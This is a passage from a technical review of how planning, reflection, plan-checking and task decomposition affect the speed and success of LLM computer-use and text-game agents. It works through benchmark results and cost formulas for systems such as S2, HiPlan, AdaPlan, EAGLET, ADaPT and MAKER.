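Most of what the researchers count as planning in these figures is choosing the next action, and a ReAct agent with no subgoals also needs a model call for that. The figures therefore don't mean that the agents spend more than half their time on subgoals. GTA1 spends three-quarters of its time on planning, but none of its stages produces a list of subgoals. S2 does plan ahead, and makes an extra planning call whenever it completes a subtask. The time those calls take is included in the 53.5%, but the study doesn't report it separately.

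The cost of checking is easier to isolate. If a stage takes a share p of the total time, removing it makes the agent faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

provided that everything else stays the same. For S2's reflection, that is 1/(1 − 0.336), or about 1.5, so a 40-minute task would take about 27 minutes. (The gain could be slightly larger, because later prompts would no longer contain the reflections.) But if the agent made more mistakes without reflection and needed half as many steps again, it would save no time at all. For GTA1's judge, the same formula gives about 1.3.

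The study has no run of S2 without reflection, so it can't show how many steps reflection saves. In the one rough comparison it includes, Claude 3.7 alone succeeded on 28% of OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps, while S2 built on Claude 3.7 reached 34.5% with a limit of 50. S2 also adds retrieval and a separate grounding model, so reflection may account for only part of that gain.

### Why late steps take longer

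One of the 39 tasks was to create a user account that could log in remotely over SSH and open only one folder. S2 succeeded on its fiftieth step, the last one allowed, after more than 40 minutes, an average of more than 48 seconds a step. GTA1 also succeeded, in 54 steps, but took almost twice as long because of its repeated planning and judging calls.

Steps late in a task can take three times as long as early ones because the prompt grows with the history. At step ten, it includes the screenshots, plans and reflections from the first nine steps. Grounding doesn't slow down like this because the small model reads only the current screenshot.

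Abhyankar and colleagues attribute most of the time spent on planning, reflection and judging calls to prefill. Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Code with caching, so much of the slowdown is avoidable. Abhyankar and colleagues list caching as a remedy and expect decoding to become the bottleneck once it is in place. Another remedy is to remove old history from the prompt, as HiAgent does.

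As long as steps keep getting slower, a plan that cuts steps saves more time than a formula with a constant time per step would predict. Suppose the time per step rises steadily from t to 3t over 50 steps. The whole run takes 100t, but the first 25 steps take only about 37t, so an agent that finishes in half the steps would need little more than a third of the time.

### Noticing a failure without escaping it

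Many of the steps achieved nothing. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the planner chose a sensible action but the grounding model kept returning the wrong coordinates.

In one task, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. It used all 100 steps, 72 of them in loops. The longest loop ran from step 23 to step 41. The planner tried to scroll through the list of search engines in the settings, but the grounding model kept pointing near the browser's tabs. The planner repeatedly reported that the list still showed the same engines, but it took 18 steps and 27 minutes before it stopped trying to scroll. The agent needed a rule for what to do after a failed action, such as trying a different route after three failures. More frequent checks would not have helped, because it had already detected the failure.

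The researchers propose a simple way to detect these loops. It compares each step with the next on four measures: the planner's text, the action, the click position and the screenshot. If at least two are similar, the agent is probably repeating itself. A program could do this without another call to the large model. In failed tasks of more than 50 steps, the method classified 66% of the steps as wasted in loops caused by grounding errors.

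### How many steps a task needs

Two computer science graduate students looked for the shortest route through each task, using sources such as the forum answers on which OSWorld's tasks are based. They checked each other's work and carried out every sequence on the benchmark's virtual machine. They could use keyboard shortcuts but, in most cases, not scripts.

OSWorld-Human also groups actions that need only one look at the screen. To fill in a search box, for example, a person clicks on it, types and presses Enter. An agent could plan all three actions from the same screenshot in one call. Grouping shortens LibreOffice Calc tasks from 13.2 steps to 4.5 on average, since most of the work happens on one visible sheet. Chrome tasks shrink only from 5.8 to 4.3, because clicks often open a new page that the agent has to see before it can continue.

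The researchers then scored 16 agents, using published records of their runs. A successful task earns the number of steps the person needed divided by the number the agent took, and a failed task earns zero. Averaged over n tasks, this gives

WES⁺ = (1/n) × Σ rₜ × (human steps / agent steps)

where rₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The final weighted efficiency score also penalises long failures:

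WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps in failed tasks / step limit)

S2 running on Gemini 2.5 was the best of the 16. It succeeded on 41.4% of tasks, but its weighted score was 15.6% against the single actions and 9.6% against the grouped ones. Some agents also ranked differently on the weighted score. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate computers, succeeded on 23.7% of tasks and had a weighted score of 11.0%, while S2 on Claude 3.7 succeeded on 34.5% and had a weighted score of 6.6%.

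The paper's best-known finding is that even the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. These numbers are the success rate divided by the two weighted scores (41.4/15.6 and 41.4/9.6), so they include the penalty for failed tasks and overstate the extra steps in successful ones. If S2's failures had used half the step limit on average, for example, the penalty would have halved its score. Its successes would then have taken about 1.3 times as many steps as the single-action routes, or 2.2 times as many as the grouped ones.

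Grouping does save time in practice. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed newer agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 91.6% whether or not it could group actions, but it took 127 seconds a task with grouping and 183 with a new screenshot after every action. The grouped runs contained more individual actions (19.9 against 16.5), but the agent sent them in only 7.1 batches. Results were less consistent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Grouping cut its time from 606 seconds to 444 at the highest reasoning setting but raised it from 305 to 358 at the second highest.

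Aggarwal and colleagues also tried speeding up the computer itself. With GPT-6 Astra at low effort, taking screenshots and carrying out actions used about 13 of the 90 seconds per task, mostly because of a fixed two-second wait after each action. A faster system cut this to a third of a second, but the average task then took 99 seconds. Some screenshots were taken before the program had responded. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window and had to request another. Any checker that relies on screenshots can likewise mark a successful action as a failure if the screenshot is taken too early.

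### When more thinking takes less time

Aggarwal and colleagues found a case where less thinking in each call made an agent slower, though it should make the agent faster if large-model calls take up nearly all the time. The table gives their results for two Gemini models on the 50 OSWorld tasks. Scores include partial credit.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
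| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Low | 33.6% | 492 s | 56.0 |
| | Medium | 57.6% | 268 s | 32.5 |
| | High | 59.6% | 337 s | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 91.6% | 127 s | 18.5 |
| | Medium | 91.6% | 250 s | 29.1 |
| | High | 87.6% | 348 s | 39.1 |

At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering text into a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. At medium effort, it wrote more than twice as many tokens per task but made 42% fewer calls. The average time per call hardly changed (8.8 seconds at low effort and 8.2 at medium), so nearly all the time saved came from making fewer calls.

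A cut this large makes it more plausible that longer thinking could halve SGO's steps, which it would have to do to make up for the time it adds. However, the two agents did different tasks.

On the original benchmark, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash already succeeded at low effort, and extra thinking only made it slower. It needed more thinking for the harder tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark's successor. Moving from low to medium effort there raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9% and its time from 1,387 to 2,052 seconds. High effort added another 1,007 seconds but only 0.3 percentage points.

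The benefit of more reasoning seems to come mainly from avoiding failures. On the 13 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed at all four reasoning settings, it took 792 seconds at low effort, 753 at medium, 817 at high and 1,132 at the highest. When the agent can already do a task, more reasoning saves little time and can make the agent much slower.

### Reflecting only when in doubt

An agent can also keep reflection but use it less often. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileUse*, built a phone agent that reflects on an action only when the model was unsure about it. The model first names the type of action, such as "click" or "swipe", in one or two tokens. Its confidence is the average log-probability of those k tokens:

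c = (1/k) × Σ log p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i. The agent reflects if c is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of −0.01, it reflects when the model gave the action type a probability of about 99% or less. This removed more than 85% of the reflections and lowered the success rate by less than 1.5 points.

Two more checks also run only when needed. One reviews the last few steps if the agent repeats an action, sees the same screen again or accumulates errors. The other reviews the whole task when the agent marks it as finished, which helps catch tasks that end one screen too early.

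Li and colleagues tested the design on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, using the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Without reflection, the agent succeeded on 49.5% of tasks. Adding all three checks, with a reflection after every action, raised this to 58.6%, and reflecting on actions only when in doubt raised it to 61.6%. The last gain of three points is three or four tasks and could be luck. With that last change, the success rate fell slightly on medium and hard tasks, so the whole improvement came from the easy ones, where unnecessary reflections may have led the agent to abandon correct actions.

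The evidence for a gain from the three checks together is stronger. They turned 18 failures into successes and, judging by the percentages, four successes into failures. If the checks made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time.

The paper counts reflections but doesn't time them, and Bai and colleagues describe the lack of honest accounting for such checks as an open problem across the field. Based on the figures for S2, a rough estimate is that skipping 85% of its reflection time without taking more steps would make it run about 1.4 times as fast, close to the limit of 1.5 for removing reflection altogether. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities. It also measures confidence only in the type of action, so a confident click in the wrong place would not trigger a reflection. In a case like GTA1's search for Bing, the check for repeated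 actions would trigger one instead.

### Where desktop agents stand now

Desktop agents have improved much since the OSWorld-Human measurements. In tests that Aggarwal and colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on OSWorld at low effort, in an average of 90 seconds. At the highest effort it scored 91.6% in 127 seconds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched both of those figures at low effort. The published human reference is 72.4% and 112 seconds, though it covers all 369 original tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

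People may still be faster at the small operations that make up these tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting a filter or moving a slider. People took 4.8 seconds on average, and the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while a new email changes what it has to do. When the benchmark was released in June, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and scored 54.8% with partial credit for the scoring criteria it met.

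Scores have risen since then. GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 76.9% on the 52 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues used, taking an average of 1,237 seconds (about 21 minutes). Full completion is still much less common. Steel lists Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 68.3% and 31.4% of tasks fully completed. On September 1, the highest strict score on AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), an index of published results, was 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures come from different harnesses and task sets, so small differences between them mean little.

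On these long tasks, too little checking seems to be a bigger problem than too much. The researchers found that agents lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through and skipped the final verification. Every model they analysed spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. On tasks that take a person about two minutes, S2 spent a third of its time reflecting, and much of that was probably unnecessary. In a task of an hour or more, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so a check at each milestone adds relatively little time and protects far more work than it would in a short task.

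## Milestones taken from past successes: HiPlan and AdaPlan

SGO writes its milestones for each task from scratch. An agent can also base milestones on similar completed tasks. HiPlan, published in August 2025, looks up such tasks in a library while the agent works. AdaPlan and EAGLET train a model to write good plans, so the agent doesn't need to look up past tasks.

### Building the library

*HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) started with records of 577 successful runs, 500 from ALFWorld and 77 from WebShop. GPT-4o divided each record into segments and described what each segment achieved, which gave 3,330 milestones. The segments average only 1.8 actions on ALFWorld and 1.1 on WebShop, so many milestones are single actions.

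To make the library searchable, a small model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two descriptions with vectors u and v is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

For a new task, HiPlan retrieves the two most similar tasks, and the agent's model uses them to write a list of milestones, called the "milestone action guide". For ALFWorld, HiPlan prompts the model to copy the wording and order of the examples as closely as possible and to change a step only if the new task requires it.

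HiPlan then writes a hint before every action. It retrieves two stored milestones that resemble the current one, along with the actions that achieved them. The model uses these and the task history to write the hint, which describes the current state, names the current milestone and states what remains to be done. If the last action was a mistake, the hint also includes a correction. The same model then chooses the action in a second call. The model that writes the hints also checks progress and decides when to move on to the next milestone.

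### Two bars of soap

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. The guide has eight milestones, from finding the first bar to disposing of the second. Once the agent is holding a bar, the hint changes the current milestone from "Pick up soapbar" to "Go to garbagecan". If the agent tries to drop the soap before it gets there, the next hint corrects the mistake. When the agent needs the second bar, the hint can include where the agent saw one earlier, so it doesn't have to search the room again.

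The hints can also be wrong. In another task, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. The guide included the cooling, but the agent put the tomato in without cooling it. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the difficulty of telling from text alone whether a milestone is complete. In a third task, the agent spent more than 40 steps looking for an egg, repeatedly opening the same refrigerator and drawers, before finding it in the garbage can. The guide could include the step of finding an egg but not the egg's location in this task.

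### What HiPlan gained

The researchers tested HiPlan with two open models on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 200 WebShop tasks. The table gives success rates. TRAD is an earlier method that retrieves pieces of past runs but has no milestones.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | TRAD | HiPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Mixtral-8x22B | 59% | 78% | 82% |
| ALFWorld | LLaMA-3.3-70B | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| WebShop | Mixtral-8x22B | 19% | 4% | 36% |
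| WebShop | LLaMA-3.3-70B | 8% | 14% | 40% |

With LLaMA, HiPlan's largest gain over ReAct on ALFWorld came on tasks with two objects, like the soap task, where success rose from 18% to 82%. But with Mixtral, HiPlan succeeded on only 71% of the tasks that involve cooling something, compared with 95% for TRAD.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the hints. Li and colleagues also ran a version that received the two similar tasks as examples but no guide or hints. Adding only the guide helped modestly. Adding the hints as well brought gains of 11 to 32 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. Hints written without the retrieved milestones worked less well, so the library also helps. But no version had hints without a guide, so the results don't show whether the agent still needs the guide once it has hints.

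On WebShop, the prompts may account for part of the gain. Every task has the same five milestones (search, browse, evaluate, configure and purchase), so the library can add little to the guide. HiPlan's prompts also include a warning that the agent can't open a second page of search results, which the published TRAD prompt lacks. And the WebShop hint gives the exact next action, so little is left to decide in the second call.

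HiPlan took an average of 28% fewer steps than the other methods on ALFWorld and 37% fewer on WebShop. The paper has no timings, but the formula from the shoe example gives a limit on how long a hint can take. If an ordinary step takes t seconds and the agent needs 28% fewer steps, an attempt is faster only if the hint adds less than 0.39t to each step. That would be hard to achieve with a second model call, although the hint partly replaces the thought that a ReAct agent would write anyway. HiPlan compares better on time per success. With LLaMA on ALFWorld, its attempts could take 1.88 times as long as ReAct's (the ratio of their success rates, 94/50) before its time per success became worse.

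A library also has to contain something similar to the new task. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so 500 demonstrations probably cover them well. (A library can also be used to save time, by storing whole plans for reuse.)

### Training the planner: AdaPlan

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, present both a way of planning, AdaPlan, and a way of training a model to do it, PilotRL. In AdaPlan, one model is both planner and executor. It writes a numbered plan, takes an action, and then revises the rest of the plan in light of the result. After step t, item i of the plan becomes

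pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t−1) if i ≤ t, and a newly written item if i > t

so the agent keeps the part it has already carried out and can change everything that follows.

PilotRL trains the model by reinforcement learning in three stages. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 writes the plans and the model earns rewards for following them. In the second, the model earns rewards for writing good plans itself. The third rewards only the result and the correct output format, so that the model learns to plan and act together.

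The researchers tested three small open models on six sets of tasks, including household chores, word games and mazes. DeepSeek-V3 scored each run from 0 to 100 for both success and efficiency, so the scores are not success rates.

| Model | ReAct, untrained | AdaPlan, untrained | Trained without plans | Trained with PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 70.4 |
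| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

Even without training, planning raised scores by 3.6 to 7.7 points. But ordinary reinforcement learning without plans brought most of the improvement, and PilotRL added another 2.8 to 7.1 points. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the rewards during training, so the trained models may have partly learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Replacing it with GPT-4o or a LLaMA model changed the scores but left PilotRL ahead.

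### AdaPlan's cost

Lu and colleagues estimate that AdaPlan uses 20% to 30% more tokens per step than ReAct, but takes 30% to 40% fewer steps on complex tasks. If tokens per step rise by a fraction a and the number of steps falls by a fraction b, the total compared with ReAct is

(1 + a)(1 − b)

AdaPlan uses 9% to 28% fewer tokens in total. In the best case, it uses 20% more tokens per step but takes 40% fewer steps, so its total is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 times the baseline. In the worst case, it uses 30% more tokens per step and takes 30% fewer steps, which gives 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. The total is unchanged when b = a/(1 + a), where a is the fractional increase in tokens per step and b is the fractional reduction in steps. If each step uses 30% more tokens, the agent has to take at least 23% fewer steps to keep the total from rising.

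One task shows how a plan can save that many steps. The agent is in a grid room and has to reach a red ball four squares ahead and three to the right. The ReAct agent turned right, lost sight of the ball, walked too far and then turned back and forth, taking more than 12 steps in all. AdaPlan worked out the route while the ball was still in view (turn right, go forward three times, turn left, go to the ball) and took six steps.

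The researchers also measured tokens and time, using Qwen2.5-7B after PilotRL training:

| Tasks | Measure | ReAct | AdaPlan | AdaPlan / ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Tokens per task | about 560 | about 450 | 0.80 |
| Complex | Time per task | about 30 s | about 22 s | 0.73 |
| Simple | Tokens per task | about 180 | about 300 | 1.67 |
| Simple | Time per task | about 6 s | about 8 s | 1.33 |

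The results for complex tasks fit the estimate. Simple tasks, such as guessing a five-letter word, have few steps to save, so planning takes more time than it saves. The two extra seconds hardly matter to one user, but they make every such task a third slower.

The comparison may favour AdaPlan because PilotRL had trained this model to work from a plan. The token counts are also surprisingly low. The plan for the red ball is more than 70 words long, and writing even half of it again at every step would add far more than 30% to a short thought and an action. Either the planner usually changed very little, or the counts leave out some of its text.

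Lu and colleagues also used the trained LLaMA model to test how often the agent should update its plan. They ran this test on BabyAI, the set of grid tasks that includes the red ball. The last column is calculated from the number of steps.

| Plan updated | Score | Average steps | Plan updates per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2 | 15.8 | about 16 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6 | 18.2 | about 9 |
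| Every 5 steps | 53.3 | 24.5 | about 5 |

Updating at every step gave the best score and took the fewest steps, but it isn't necessarily the fastest. If an update takes x times as long as an action, a run takes as long as 15.8 + 15.8x actions with an update at every step, and 18.2 + 9.1x with one every two steps. Updating at every step is faster only if x is below about 0.36. The model had also learned to act on a fresh plan at every step, so part of the decline with less frequent updates may reflect its lack of practice with older plans.

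### AdaPlan-H: how much detail to include

AdaPlan-H has a similar name to AdaPlan but comes from a different group. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to vary how detailed its plans are. Each plan has one to three levels, each covering the whole task in more detail than the one before.

To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write five three-level plans for each task. They cut each plan off after its first, second or third level, which gave 15 candidates. LLaMA-3.1-8B then tried the task several times with each candidate. The researchers kept the plan with the highest average score, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest levels.

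With the same LLaMA model carrying out the plans, AdaPlan-H scored 59.0% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 23.9%, 38.1% and 50.8% for planners that always wrote one, two or three levels. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, always writing three levels worked slightly better than adapting the number, scoring 56.0 against 55.3 on unfamiliar tasks and 62.6 against 58.8 on familiar ones. Writing fewer levels should still save some time, but Tan and colleagues don't measure how much.

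Their baseline results show that even a strong model can write plans that hurt performance. They gave five executors plans from GPT-4o, which had seen examples but had not been trained to write plans. Compared with ReAct, the plans raised the score in nine of ten comparisons on ScienceWorld but lowered it in eight of ten on ALFWorld. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 75.4% to 54.5%.

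### EAGLET: filtering out plans that hurt

EAGLET removes such plans from its training data by testing them. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained this small planner to write one plan before the task begins. The harness adds the plan to the task instructions, so any model can execute it.

DeepSeek-V3.1 first wrote plans based on records of completed tasks. Two executors then attempted each task with and without the plan. One was LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the other was a version of the same model that reinforcement learning had made much better at these tasks. If r is the score on the task, the researchers kept a plan only if

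r(with plan) ≥ r(without plan)

for both executors. Using two versions of one model means that their skill at the tasks is the main difference between them. A plan has to be clear enough for the weak executor without leading the strong one away from something that already works. The filter does let through plans that make no difference, and with one run on each side, luck can decide whether a plan passes.

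After learning from these plans, the planner went through reinforcement learning. For each executor, a new plan earned

1.2^(n − m) if it raised the score, and 0 otherwise

where n is the number of steps without the plan and m the number with it. A plan that turns a ten-step failure into an eight-step success earns 1.2², or 1.44. But if the executor already completes the task perfectly, no plan can raise its score, so a plan that merely saves steps earns nothing.

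The planner still reduced the average number of steps across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, from 13.0 to 11.1 for GPT-4.1 and from 11.4 to 9.4 for GPT-5. EAGLET adds only one call to a small model per task, which should take less time than the two GPT-5 steps it saves, though Si and colleagues don't report times.

Scores rose less for stronger executors. Across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, the average rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. Today's models would probably gain even less on these benchmarks.

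With GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, the average score was 75.5 without a plan, 79.5 with plans GPT-4.1 wrote itself and 84.0 with plans from EAGLET. Without the filter, the score with EAGLET was 81.7. That 2.3-point difference amounts to only about six tasks, so the evidence for the filter is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole.

### A pilot study in which planning hurt

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a much worse result for planning. Its agent answered questions that require a chain of four facts, and a program checked the agent's work, for instance by rejecting empty answers. In this September 2026 pilot, only 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan answered correctly, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not carry one out. The runs that carried out a plan also took more steps, 15.6 on average against 10.9.

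In one question, the agent had to identify the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born, then the Italian navigator who explored its eastern coast for England, and finally the navigator's son. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. But the second item in its plan was to find the "navigator father" of a person associated with that region, and the agent found the wrong man. The third was to find who had explored the east coast of the previous result, which was now a person. The agent answered James Cook and never recovered. Each answer passed the program's checks because no check tested whether an item in the plan made sense after the previous one.

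This shows how an early mistake can spread through a plan, but the totals are not a clean comparison of planning with not planning:

- The pilot used only five questions and one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B.
- Many of the runs were repeats. The model always chose its most likely output, and Afoud and Wu report that second passes reproduced the first exactly. (This can't be quite right for the main planning version, which got 1 of 10 runs correct. Two identical passes would give an even number.)
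- The researchers sorted the runs afterwards. Ten of the 15 unplanned runs came from a version without a planner. The other five came from a version with one, but a model acting as judge had rejected every plan, so the agent worked without any.
- Dividing 12 steps among four subtasks leaves three for each, just enough to search, read and answer. A failed search left no room for another try.

The Cabot question doesn't isolate the harm from planning either, because no version of the agent answered it correctly. The pilot supports checking how a plan's parts fit together more than it supports avoiding planning. In informal runs with larger models and no checks, the agent did better with a planner than without.

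### Plans that look good and plans that help

One possible safeguard is to have a person or a model read several plans and choose the best one before it is used. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. People said which plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it. In total, 126 people carried out plans 4,388 times, and a GPT-4o agent worked through the same plans.

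The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led to more accurate and faster answers, after adjusting for the skill of the people who used it. The table shows how often each judge preferred the more helpful of the two plans. Guessing would give 50%. Reward models are trained to score answers, mostly based on human preferences.

| Judge | Helped people: maths | Helped people: trivia | Helped the agent: maths | Helped the agent: trivia |
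|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% | 39–43% | 35–43% |

People were barely better than chance at picking the plans that helped people. GPT-4o was also barely better than chance at picking the plans that helped an agent running on GPT-4o, and the reward models did worse than chance at picking plans for that agent.

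Some flaws appear only when somebody tries to follow the plan. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second, but searching for that phrase led to the unhelpful page for *John Carter*. Everyone who used the first plan answered correctly, compared with only 67% of those who used the second. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, which a judge that looks only for incorrect steps would miss.

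This is a weakness in PilotRL's second stage, where DeepSeek-V3 scores plans for correctness, clarity and format, although the reward also depends on the task's outcome. EAGLET filters plans only by their results, but testing one plan requires four attempts at the task, two with the plan and two without. This is practical in training but not while a user is waiting.

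## How finely to divide a task: ADaPT and MAKER

SGO always writes four subgoals, and AdaPlan-H picks one of three levels of detail before the agent starts. ADaPT instead lets the agent try the whole task first and divides it only if the agent fails. MAKER divides the task into the smallest possible steps from the start and has several model calls vote on each one. It made more than a million moves in a puzzle this way without an error.

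### ADaPT: dividing only after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, combine an executor, a planner and a short program that controls them. The executor is a ReAct agent with a limit of 15 or 20 steps, and it ends by writing either "task completed" or "task failed". The planner usually writes three to five subtasks. The program follows this procedure:

1. If the task lies below the depth limit, report failure.
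2. Let the executor try the task. If it reports success, stop.
3. Otherwise, have the planner divide the task into subtasks joined by "and" or "or".
4. Apply the same procedure to each subtask, one level deeper.
5. Combine the results. Subtasks joined by "and" must all succeed, while "or" needs only one success.

"Or" is useful for searches. To find a mug, the agent looks on the countertop, and checks the cabinet only if it hasn't found one. With a depth limit of 1, ADaPT is just a ReAct agent.

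The researchers built a text game, TextCraft, from the recipes in Minecraft. The agent can fetch raw materials, craft items and list what it has. Suppose it has to make a dark oak sign, which takes six dark oak planks and a stick. One log makes four planks, and one plank makes a stick. An example in the planner's own prompt gets the planks wrong, because it fetches one log and then crafts planks twice, which takes two logs. ADaPT could recover from this mistake as follows:

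- **Level 1:** The executor fails to make the sign. The planner divides the task into getting six planks, getting a stick and crafting the sign.
- **Level 2:** The executor fails to get six planks, because the game supplies only raw materials. The planner tells it to fetch one log, craft four planks and craft four more.
- **Level 3:** The executor fetches the log and crafts four planks, but has no log left for the next four. The planner tells it to fetch another log and craft the planks.
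- **Level 4:** The executor does both and now has eight planks.

Back at level 2, the executor turns one plank into a stick and uses six of the remaining seven planks for the sign. The task would have failed with a limit of three levels. A more capable executor could have fetched the missing log without a new plan, so the amount of planning depends on the model as well as the task.

### What ADaPT gained

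The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Reflexion retries the whole task after writing notes on what went wrong.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan, then execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| ReAct with retries | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

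Each figure comes from a single run through the tasks, and WebShop had only 100 tasks, so ADaPT's lead over Reflexion there could be due to chance. The gain on TextCraft is much larger. ADaPT raised success from 26.9% to 78.2% for items with two levels of ingredients, and from 1.8% to 38.7% for items with three.

ADaPT helped weak executors most. It raised success on a set of practice tasks in ALFWorld from 3.3% to 41.7% when the executor's prompt showed only basic skills, such as picking up or heating an object.

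Prasad and colleagues counted model calls but did not time them. ADaPT made about as many as Reflexion or ReAct with retries, and generally more than plain ReAct or a fixed plan. Trying first saves time only if the executor succeeds often enough. Suppose an attempt takes A seconds, planning and carrying out the parts takes D seconds, and the executor succeeds unaided with probability q. Trying first takes A + (1 − q)D seconds on average, and dividing first takes D, so trying first is faster when

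q > A/D

At ReAct's 43.3% success rate on ALFWorld, trying the whole task first saves time only if the divided version takes more than 2.3 times as long as an attempt. Failed attempts often use up all their steps, which makes trying first less attractive, but they may also leave useful materials behind.

### If the agent doesn't notice that it failed

ADaPT calls the planner only when the executor reports a failure. Suppose the executor recognises a share d of its failures, and dividing the task fixes a share g of those. The success rate is then

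q + (1 − q) × d × g

If q = 0.4 and g = 0.5, an executor that recognises every failure reaches a 70% success rate. An executor that recognises half of its failures reaches 55%. A perfect planner (g = 1) would raise that 55% only to 70%.

GPT-3.5 overestimated its success rate only slightly on ALFWorld and TextCraft, but by more than 30 points on WebShop. A WebShop product can match some of a customer's requirements and not others, and the agent often accepted a partial match. ADaPT then stopped when it should have divided the task further. In TextCraft, a program could reliably check for success by counting the planks in the inventory, but it is harder to check whether a sofa is what the customer wanted.

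### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent can't repair a mistake, the probability that s steps all succeed is

pˢ

At 99% per step, that is 82% for 20 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that success falls faster on long tasks than this formula predicts with a constant error rate. The review suggests that one cause is agents' limited ability to detect and undo mistakes. But the formula already assumes that agents can't undo mistakes, so success can fall faster only if errors become more frequent later in a task.

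Failures can also concentrate in a few runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context filling up.

### MAKER: a vote on every move

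The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab developed MAKER, reports that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

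*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests MAKER, a three-part method, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

In each call, the model makes one move, given the current position, the previous move and a rule. The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model writes its move and the new position, and both go into the next call.

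A program throws out any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. It also checks that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once in the new position.

In voting, the model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the vote could end at 3–0 or 4–1.

### How reliable the votes are

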